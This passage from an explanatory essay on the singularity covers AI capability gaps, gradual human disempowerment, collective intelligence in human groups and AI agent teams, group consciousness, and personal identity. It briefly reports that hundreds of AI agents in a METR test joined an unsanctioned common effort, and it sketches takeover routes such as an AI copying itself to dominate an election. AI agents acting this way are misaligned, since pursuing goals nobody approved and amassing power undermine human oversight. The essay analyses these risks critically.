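The gap is wider below the top models. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and its comparison of American and Chinese models. The cybersecurity figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

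| Followers | Lag behind the leaders | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison | January to May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

The first lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of it uses private questions or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Even the smaller figure for general ability is slightly above the three-month average Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025.

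Money and chips are highly concentrated, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the *Financial Times* put the year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. But no single company accounts for most of the spending, so this pattern favours a small group of rivals over a single winner. Computing power also does not guarantee the lead. In September Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, yet Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's October index. One site is only a rough guide to a company's total computing power, however.

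### What companies hold back

Rankings of released models could miss a large lead inside a company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Epoch warns that the leading companies still do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Cybersecurity has led AI companies to restrict access to their models more often. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. During testing, the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The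 Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that a model can have large effects while few people have access to it, although other AI tools may have contributed to the increase.

Secrecy can hide a follower's progress as well as a leader's, so the gap between the top companies could be larger or smaller than it appears. Restricting a model that can find thousands of software flaws protects the public from criminals, but it also leaves that ability in fewer hands, which is a different safety risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence could seize power, and recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

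The close race is good evidence that nobody has pulled far ahead yet, but much weaker evidence that nobody will, because Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with a close race until shortly before one system pulls ahead.

### Losing control without a single winner

Even if no AI system pulls ahead of the others, people might not stay in charge. In Yudkowsky's version of Hanson's scenario, AIs trade improvements with one another while people fall behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

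*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose control by handing tasks to AI one at a time, even if no AI pulled ahead of the others. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and people create and choose the culture they share. If AI fills these roles instead, institutions can prosper without most people and so have less reason to serve them. Companies and countries that keep people in these roles at a higher cost are at a disadvantage against their competitors.

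The losses would reinforce one another. Companies that employed few people could lobby for laws that suited their AIs, and governments that collected little tax from wages would have less to fear from voters. AI-written media could persuade people that all this was acceptable. Each AI might obey its owner while this happened, so making individual systems safe would not solve the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Another reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and have great political influence. People could also instruct their own AIs to defend their interests, which would help them notice many of the dangers sooner.

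The example of pensioners shows that people can keep political power when the economy no longer needs their work, but pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on revenue that takes few citizens to produce. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. It doesn't show that they would survive if AI also replaced the police, the civil service and the army, whose members can now refuse to act against the public.

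### What would settle the matter

The most informative measurement would compare the time rivals take to match each advance with the time capability takes to double. If both times shrink together, the field should stay close, as Hanson expects. If capability doubles every month and rivals still need four months to catch up, the leader's advantage grows to a factor of 16, even though its lead in time has not changed.

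Public release dates are too unreliable to show whether one company is pulling ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could record when each company first had a given ability internally and publish the dates later. If one company moved further ahead in most fields for several models in a row, while its rivals had similar computing power, that would be a strong sign that improvements had stopped spreading between companies.

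Measuring gradual disempowerment requires other indicators, such as workers' share of income, governments' dependence on wage taxes, and how often people overrule an AI's decision and make the change last. These could worsen for years while the leading companies remained evenly matched.

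## Can a group of minds act as one mind?

Many minds together might form the greater-than-human intelligence that a singularity requires, even if no single AI does. Heylighen's global brain and Goertzel's mindplex, a mind made of minds, both depend on this. Groups often do things that no member could do alone, but that doesn't show that a group has a mind of its own, since a rowing crew does this too and nobody thinks it has one.

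### Four tests

Four tests, each more demanding than the last, help to sort the evidence:

1. The group does better than its average member.
2. The group does better than its best member.
3. The group carries information that no member carries.
4. The group holds goals and controls its members over time.

Beating the average member is so easy that some groups cannot fail to match it. Suppose several people estimate a number, and the group's answer is the average of their guesses. Then:

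group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their guesses

Variance is never negative, so by this measure the group is never worse than its average member. The group can beat its best member if the errors cancel. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105, which is closer than any of the guesses. If they guess 110, 120 and 130, the average is 120, and the person who guessed 110 is closer than the group.

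A group can also beat its best member just by doing more work. Four people can search a house faster than one, but one person with four times as long might search it equally well. For a fair comparison, the lone member should have as much total time or computing power as the group.

### Information that only the whole carries

A lamp with switches at the top and bottom of a staircase shows how a whole can carry information that its parts lack. If each switch's two positions are labelled 0 and 1, and the lamp is on when the positions differ, it follows the rule logicians call "exclusive-or".

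| Upper switch | Lower switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | Off |

If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, which is on half the time whichever position that switch is in. Someone who sees both switches knows whether the lamp is on. Each switch alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the lamp, and the two together give 1 bit.

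A method called partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources give about something into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source could supply alone, as with two copies of the same newspaper. Synergy is information available only from both sources together. In the lamp example, the entire bit of information is synergy.

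A group without synergy knows only what its members know separately. Synergy shows that a group is more than a collection of separate parts, but it doesn't show that the group has a mind, since two switches and a lamp also have synergy.

### Human groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have a similar factor by studying 699 people in groups of two to five.

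In the first of two experiments, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining, and then played checkers against a computer. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor for only 18%. The correlation between c and success at checkers was 0.52, which means c accounted for about 27% of the variation in those results. In the second experiment, with 152 groups, the two factors accounted for 44% and 20% of the variation in scores.

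The members' own intelligence predicted c only weakly. Across both experiments, c had a correlation of 0.15 with a group's average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of its smartest member. The correlation with social sensitivity, measured by asking people to read emotions from pictures of eyes, was slightly higher at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, with a correlation of −0.41 between c and unequal turn-taking.

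None of this shows that the groups outperformed their members. The factor c measures how well a group performs relative to other groups, so a group with a high c could still do worse than its best member working alone. In the second experiment, 63 people each did the final task, an architectural design problem, alone. The paper reports how well intelligence predicted their scores but doesn't compare those scores with the groups'.

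*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How well a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skills did. The factor also appears in groups that communicate only by text. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, it accounted for 49% of the variation among face-to-face groups and 41% among online groups.

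Critics doubt that a collective intelligence factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that it explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some participants had barely tried. A group that makes no effort does badly at everything, which can look like low collective intelligence. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support this explanation.

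The replication record is harder to answer. *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples, found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but that every independent attempt failed at least partly. Only seven of the samples were independent, and differences in tasks may explain some of the failures. Across the available studies, the factor's pooled correlation with performance on later tasks is about 0.26, half the figure for checkers, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation instead of 27%.

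Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favour a model with three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their totals for studies, people and groups match those of the 2021 analysis, so the paper does not look like new evidence that the factor is real.

*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* comes closer to measuring what a group knows as a whole. It applies a measure from consciousness research that is high when the parts of a system behave differently but strongly affect one another. Among 68 groups of four people, those with more integrated information did better on a varied set of tasks. The measure is related to synergy but not identical to it, and a correlation cannot show that integration made the groups perform better.

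### Linked brains

In BrainNet, an experiment that a University of Washington team published in 2019, three people played a game like Tetris through a direct link between their brains. Two senders saw the whole screen and decided whether the falling block needed rotating. The receiver controlled the block but could not see the gap it had to fit.

1. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which.
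2. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head produced a flash of light for yes and no flash for no.
3. The receiver chose whether to rotate the block, also through scalp electrodes.
4. The senders saw the result and could send one correction.

Five groups made the right choice in 81% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The link carried very little information. Each sender transmitted one bit per round, so the receiver got at most four bits per trial. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, 81% accuracy on a yes-or-no question amounts to 0.3 bits of useful information per trial.

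The group did much better than the receiver could have done alone, but either sender with a keyboard would presumably have been right almost every time. If the three would have scored 100%, 100% and 50% by themselves, their average would be 83%, which the linked group did not beat. The task also did not require synergy, because both senders knew the whole answer.

The game would test synergy if each sender saw one of two switches and the receiver had to say whether the lamp was on. To do better than chance, the receiver would have to combine two messages that are useless separately. Success would show that the link can support combined thinking, but not that the group has thoughts of its own, because the answer would still be in one person's head.

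### Teams of AI agents

AI agents make fair comparisons between individuals and groups easier, because researchers can run the same model alone or in a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used nine models and six sets of tasks to compare a lone agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that answered to a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Every setup had the same limit on total steps, so the lone agent could take more steps than any team member.

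| Task | Lone agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The figures are average success rates across models. Every member of a team ran on the same model, so its best member was no more capable than its average one. In financial analysis, the teams therefore beat both their best and their average members. This result is weaker because the teams used far more computing than the lone agent, despite the equal limit on steps. According to Kim and colleagues, the teams processed 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text.

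Teams did better at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. By contrast, a single agent can build a wall in Minecraft in three quick steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the stock of materials, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the stock.

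Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than lone agents on average. They tended to do worse on tasks where a lone agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study used models from 2025 and earlier. Stronger models should succeed that often on more tasks, so teams would help less unless people gave them harder work.

Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams of agents built applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. This finding does not cover the quality of the applications.

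### A society of two million agents

Moltbook is a social network where over two million AI agents post and comment. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a large population becomes intelligent as a group without anyone organising it. They planted agents that looked like ordinary members and had them post three kinds of task.

| Task | Posts | Share with no answer | Quality of the answers |
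|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 0.19% of all questions |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Writing the next number in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

On the exam questions, models working alone scored 7% (GPT-5.2) and 16% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Most of the difference came from questions that no agent answered, but the agents also did worse on the 35 questions that at least one of them answered. At least one comment was correct on four of these, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. These numbers are too small for fine comparisons, since GPT-5.2 got only three of the same 35 right in another run.

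To test whether the discussions still contained useful ideas, Li and colleagues removed comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better, five did worse and one did the same. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

Moltbook therefore did not perform better than its best members. But its agents had no particular reason to answer, and people on an ordinary social network would probably ignore most exam questions from strangers too. The experiment shows that size alone does not make a group intelligent, but it did not test what the same two million agents could do with shared goals and a way of dividing the work.

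The arithmetic posts show that agents could combine facts from several sources when they tried. Even then, a single agent read all the facts and worked out the answer, so the solution was not one that only the group had.

### Signs of synergy among language models

A team of agents might beat a single agent simply by making more attempts, so a win doesn't establish that the team is greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) observes that researchers often draw that conclusion from a win, and describes an experiment that measured synergy directly.

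In the experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each chose a number to try to make the total match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 500 and every agent chooses 60, for a total of 600. If they all then go down by 20, the total falls to 400, which is too low, and they can swing back and forth indefinitely. They do better if some change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

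Riedl ran 600 groups using GPT-4.1, 200 with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his measures of synergy was:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), summed over all agents k

V is how far the group's total is from the target, Xₖ is agent k's choice, t is the round, and I is how much information one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's current total predicts its next total better than the members' separate choices do. Redundancy lowers S, so a negative value does not rule out synergy.

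After corrections for bias, S was typically above zero with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual significance test individually, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from pooling the groups, and it does not show which of them had it.

Only the prompt to think about others led the agents to settle into stable, complementary roles that served their shared aim. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that groups need members who agree on the aim and contribute different things, which matches research on human teams.

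The group would very probably not beat a single agent, and he did not claim that it would. One agent that controlled the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range, so the synergy helped the agents overcome a difficulty that existed only because there were several of them. In earlier runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37% of those for a group of three.

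### Goals and control

None of these experiments shows a group holding its own goals over time, because the researchers set the goals and each group worked for a few hours at most. Companies and states are better examples. A company can pursue the same aim for a century even as all its employees are replaced, and it can dismiss people who work against it. Evans and colleagues point out that corporations and states already act in ways no member can fully control.

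In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose a council has agreed to build a bridge only if it is both safe and affordable.

| Councillor | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the council build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
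| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. To be consistent, the council must either build a bridge that most members oppose or deny something that most members believe. If it consistently follows a rule for settling such conflicts, its view is more than a count of its members' opinions.

This is a good argument that groups can be agents with their own aims and judgements. It is weaker evidence that they are minds, because the council's rule may be a single sentence, and the individual councillors still do all the thinking about bridges.

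AI agents can also adopt a shared aim that nobody gave them. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents in a test had joined an unsanctioned common effort. A crowd of people can do this too, but it usually breaks up when the occasion passes. A group would show evidence of lasting control if it kept its aim after many members had left and corrected members who abandoned that aim.

### What a mindplex or global brain would still have to show

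| Group | Beats its average member | Beats its best member | Carries information no member has | Holds goals and controls members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in c-factor studies | Not measured | Not measured | Possibly | Not tested |
| BrainNet | Probably not | No | No | No |
| AI teams, financial analysis | Yes | Yes | Not measured | No, the goal came from outside |
| AI teams, Minecraft planning | No | No | Not measured | No, the goal came from outside |
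| Moltbook | Unclear | No | No sign of it | No |
| AI agents in the number game | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, on pooled evidence | No, the goal came from outside |
| Companies and states | Yes, on large projects | Yes, on large projects | Probably | Yes |

Companies and states have the best record, although nobody has measured their synergy in a controlled experiment. They also show that a group could pass all four tests without being a mindplex, which needs a shared centre of attention where the group's own thinking happens.

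An experiment on a mindplex could start by giving the mindplex and its most capable member equal computing power and comparing their results on long, varied projects. Researchers could then replace the members one at a time. If the group's plans and memories survived after all the original members were gone, they would belong to the group rather than to any one member. Replacing the coordinator would be the most informative step, because a group that lost its purpose along with its coordinator would have been only carrying out the coordinator's plans. The members would also have to keep their own goals and sometimes get their way, because otherwise the group would be one mind with many parts.

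A global brain's best member might be the most capable AI model of the day, which would be much harder to outperform than the best person. Its proponents also say that no one is in control, so it would have to correct harmful members without relying on a company or government to decide who they are. Wikipedia's editors manage something like this because they share a purpose and a set of rules, but nobody has shown that the Internet as a whole has either.

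## Consciousness, identity and the worth of human survival

Most philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A group could pass every test of acting as one mind without being conscious in this sense. If the minds that follow a singularity are conscious, their lives can go well or badly for them, but if they are not, a world without people might contain no conscious beings.

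### The argument that the United States is conscious

Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, not because they have immaterial souls. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that anyone who believes this should probably accept group consciousness too:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being need not be very intelligent.
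2. Aliens that talked and acted much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some of these aliens could have brains in several separate pieces, or brains built from smaller animals, and they would still be conscious.
4. The United States, considered as one large thing with people as its parts, processes information, monitors itself and responds to threats at least as well as a rabbit.
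5. The United States therefore probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.

In one thought experiment, mammoth-like visitors have ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. They learn our language, take jobs and enjoy Shakespeare, though none of the insects knows who he was. Few people who worked beside such a visitor would call it unconscious just because its head contained insects.

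The comparison between the United States and a brain is weaker. Schwitzgebel estimates that Americans are linked by about 10^14 visual connections, roughly as many as a brain has. He gets this figure by multiplying 300 million people by 100 million light-sensitive cells and counting one three-hundredth of the result as communication. Very little of that light affects what anyone thinks, though he says much the same is true of signals between neurons. His better reply is that a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, so consciousness may not need so many connections.

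Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a country's complex abilities come mainly from its citizens' own abilities and only slightly from the connections between citizens. If two little people in an animal's head steered it by talking to each other, the animal would not obviously have a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that specialised parts of a human brain also do much of its work before sharing the results. But a single diplomat can understand a whole treaty, and no part of the brain can understand anything that complex without the rest.

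Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, denies consciousness to groups that depend on their members' thoughts about the group. Soldiers defend the United States because they think of it as their country, whereas hypothetical insects that together form an animal know nothing of that animal. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that this rule looks ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. The rule might also exclude a mindplex, since its members would probably know that they belonged to it.

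Schwitzgebel is not sure his conclusion is true. He thinks the argument may instead be a challenge to materialists to find a principled rule that excludes the United States from being conscious, or a reason to distrust universal theories of consciousness.

### Could both a mindplex and its members be conscious?

Integrated information theory has a rule that would exclude the United States from being conscious. In the theory, integrated information, or Φ (phi), measures how far a system's cause-and-effect structure goes beyond that of its separate parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) explains that, under the exclusion postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

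In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) apply the rule to two people talking. The pair has some integrated information (Φ), but much less than either brain, so there are two minds and no third one. If the two linked their brains so strongly that the pair's Φ exceeded that of each brain, a single "über-mind" would replace both minds.

If the exclusion postulate is true, a mindplex as Goertzel defines it cannot exist, at least if both of his levels of consciousness involve feeling. The whole overlaps with its members, so at any moment either the members are conscious or the whole is. A designer could avoid the overlap by giving the group's mind separate hardware, but that mind would then be another member rather than a mind made of the others. Tononi and Koch also suspect that an ordinary digital computer would break up into many tiny systems with almost no experience, whatever program it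 ran. If they are right, AIs on such computers would not be conscious members of a mindplex.

The main argument for the exclusion postulate is that it avoids counting the same causes twice. Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election with enough questions on the ballot could integrate more information than any voter's brain. Under the postulate, every voter would then lose consciousness, perhaps when one more postal vote arrived, even though nobody would behave any differently. This is a strong reason to doubt the postulate. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* suggests a version of the theory that weakens or drops the postulate, which would let conscious people belong to a conscious group.

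Philosophers also disagree about whether real groups are integrated enough to be conscious. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, uses integrated information theory to argue that corporations and states can be agents without being conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that this conclusion is premature, because groups could in principle become integrated enough.

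Global workspace theory, the source of Goertzel's theater metaphor, does not rule out one conscious system inside another. In this theory, whatever reaches the shared stage is conscious. A group could share a few important items with all its members while each member's brain did the same internally. *CTM-AI* (2026) describes a program that shares information this way without a central manager. Its parts compete, and the winner's information goes to all of them. Engineers can therefore build a workspace for a group, but this does not show that the group feels anything. Supporters of the theory developed it for single brains, and might add a requirement that groups do not meet.

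*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* proposes that machine consciousness belongs to communicating groups rather than individual models. On this view, a society of AIs could be conscious even if its members were not, but it would not be a mindplex.

Neither leading theory of consciousness is well enough established to settle the question. In 2025, a collaboration that included supporters of both theories published brain recordings from 256 people, and the results contradicted some predictions of each.

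Goertzel, a panpsychist, believes that everything has at least some elementary form of experience. In his view, a mindplex would certainly have experience, but it is an open question whether its organisation would make that experience focused and self-aware. The difficulty is explaining how small experiences combine into a larger one. Tononi and Koch quote William James's example, in which twelve men each think of one word of a sentence and nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Goertzel could answer that the men do not interact, while the members of a mindplex would. But panpsychism alone does not explain why interaction should produce a new conscious subject rather than only give each man more information.

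### Would a growing mind remain the same person?

Even if the resulting minds are conscious, the people who merged or grew into them might not have survived. Vinge argued that an immortal mind must grow, because after a few thousand years at the same capacity it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". He then asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the soul it started as.

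A mind with fixed capacity need not repeat itself. Even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, so a mind could keep having new thoughts by forgetting old ones. But forgetting also removes the original person. If a mind replaced 1% of its memories and traits each year, half of the originals would remain after 69 years, and only about one in 23,000 after 1,000 years. A mind that kept everything and doubled in size each century would still have all of the originals after 1,000 years, but they would make up only 1/1,024 of the whole.

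The philosopher Derek Parfit's view helps to compare these cases. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. Such connections include remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping the same character. They come in degrees, so survival can be better or worse instead of all or nothing.

By this standard, growth is much better than forgetting, because the small original part can remain fully connected to its past. But storing the old memories isn't enough. People can keep childhood diaries without caring about anything the child cared about. Vinge's worry remains if the enlarged mind's original values no longer influence what it does.

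### Two people who merge for a year

Vinge expected that minds could copy and merge parts of themselves after the singularity. In 1971, Parfit had imagined similar creatures that fuse every autumn and divide every spring.

Suppose Anna and Ben merge on 1 January into one person who has the memories of both. On 31 December this person splits into two. One has Anna's body and earlier memories, the other has Ben's, and both remember the shared year.

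Anna and Ben can't both have been the merged person, because then Anna would have been Ben, and she wasn't. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them was. So by strict identity, it seems neither survived January, although two people who closely resemble them went home in December. Parfit would say this description makes the event sound much worse than it was, since each regained nearly everything that mattered.

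David Lewis, another philosopher, tried to preserve identity by saying that there were two people all along, who shared one stretch of life as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. This works well if Anna and Ben separate cleanly. But suppose both people who emerge have an equal mixture of Anna's and Ben's memories. Each could then be a continuation of either, and there would be four people by Lewis's method, although there were never more than two bodies.

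Merging also forces choices between their values. If Anna is a vegetarian and Ben hunts, the merged person cannot live by both sets of values. Ben might come back in December with no wish to hunt again. That would weaken his connection to his earlier self, but he might consider it an improvement. Parfit compared fusion to marriage, which can be a great success or a disaster.

Another philosopher, Bernard Williams, gave a reason to doubt that psychological connections are all that matters. If you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, you are afraid, and learning that your memories will be gone by then hardly helps. Anna might likewise dread an operation planned for the merged person in June, even if her character will have changed greatly by then. Her fear suggests that she expects to be there, but fear can mislead, and it evolved in creatures that could not merge.

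It is also unclear when two linked people would become one. Vinge wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection could distinguish self from others. The two halves of a brain communicate through about 200 million fibres, while speech carries at most a few dozen bits a second, so a threshold might lie somewhere between. But high bandwidth alone is not enough, because two data centres can exchange backups very quickly without forming a self.

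### Terrans, Cosmists and Cyborgists

Even if nobody survives as the same person, better minds might replace us. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis described three positions on whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects that could become trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people.

Cosmists want to build artilects even if this endangers humanity. Their best argument is that greater minds could have far more knowledge, beauty and happiness than we can, and that preferring ourselves because we are human is a prejudice. But this shows at most that it would be good for such minds to exist. It does not justify killing people to make room for them, just as parents may not replace a child with a happier one. The argument also assumes that artilects would be conscious. Bostrom warned of a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them,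 which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If Tononi and Koch are right that ordinary digital computers cannot be conscious, replacing humanity with artilects that run on them would produce such a future.

Terrans want to prevent artilects from ever existing, and de Garis expected some of them to kill Cosmists to stop them from building them. Terrans can argue that extinction is irreversible and that most of the people at risk have not agreed to take that risk. Williams also defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined wise aliens who decided that the universe would be better without us, and thought the proper question for a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" The strongest objection to a permanent ban is that it would also give up everything artilects could do for people, including curing diseases that will otherwise kill many of those the ban protects.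 Most of the Terrans' safety argument would also support a temporary delay, which would give up fewer of these benefits.

Cyborgists want people to become artilects themselves, so that nobody has to be pushed aside. Vinge called something like this the best outcome we could ask for. Humans would be their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. The main objection is de Garis's argument that the human part would soon become negligible. In his example, a mother adds a grain of computing matter to her baby's brain and in effect loses the baby. The example is persuasive because a baby has few memories or plans that could survive the change. An adult who merged slowly could keep a whole character, and on Parfit's view, whether that character lasts matters more than its share of the new mind.

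De Garis mostly sided with the Cosmists, though with serious doubts, and predicted that the dispute would lead to a war later this century that would kill billions.

### Counting minds that can copy and merge

A society of people and artificial minds would need a way to count votes. Elections now give each adult one vote, which works because nobody can make an adult copy of herself overnight. Suppose an AI lives among 100 human voters and makes 199 copies of itself before an election. If every mind has one vote, the AI and its copies have 200 of the 300 votes. The table compares this rule with two others.

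| Rule | An AI makes 199 copies | Anna and Ben merge | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 200 votes | 1 vote | Rewards copying and penalises merging |
| Copies divide a vote, and merged minds add theirs | 1 vote between them | 2 votes | Copies that have lived apart for decades still have 1/200 of a vote each |
| A change in the number of minds counts after 18 years | 1 vote, then 200 | 2 votes, then 1 | Delays a takeover by copying but does not prevent it |

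Cosmists could call it unfair to make copies share a vote, since human parents do not divide theirs with their children. But children grow up to disagree with their parents, while fresh copies would nearly always vote alike. If voting is meant to pool independent judgements, 200 near-identical copies should count for only slightly more than one voter. If it is meant to protect each voter's interests, every copy that can suffer has a claim to a vote. A society could protect copies with rights that no majority can remove, while limiting how much their numbers affect elections.

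Welfare is harder to count because nobody knows which systems have any. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combine theories of consciousness with evidence about how AI systems work. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models can be conscious run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, but they warn that this range is not established. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Chalmers asks how many subjects one AI system contains. The possible subjects include the model, each piece of hardware that runs it, and each conversation.

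Imagine one model that runs on 10,000 machines and holds 10 million conversations.

| What counts as one subject | Number | Expected conscious subjects at 0.01 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Each machine | 10,000 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Each conversation | 10 million | 100,000 | 8 million |

The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of 10 million, while the disagreement about probability changes it by a factor of only 80. Being wrong in either direction about whether a system can feel could be serious. Chandaria and colleagues mention Thomas Metzinger's warning that copying minds able to suffer, and running them at high speed, could cause an explosion of suffering. They also warn that protecting systems that feel nothing could take resources from people and animals that do.

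Exact copies also make it hard to say how much pain exists. Suppose every component of a conscious computer has a backup that does the same thing at the same moment. If two identical processes contain twice as much pain as one, separating the backups into a second computer might double the pain, although neither computer would report any change. If identical processes count only once, torturing a second copy in exactly the same way as the first would do no further harm, which is even harder to accept.

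A mindplex might have welfare of its own, in addition to that of its members. *Just aware enough* (2026) finds little guidance on when to assess artificial systems as individuals and when to assess them as a collective. If a mindplex and its 100 members are all conscious, there are 101 subjects, and a single injury might hurt both a member and the whole. It would be right to count both pains if there were two experiences, but wrong if the whole only registered that a member was in pain.

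The number of minds may not be a whole number. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) lists unity and privacy among the features that consciousness may or may not require. If it requires neither, two minds could share only some of their experiences. Welfare might still be measurable, because one could add up experiences, such as hours of pain, without deciding whose they were. Votes could not be counted this way, since each has to belong to someone.
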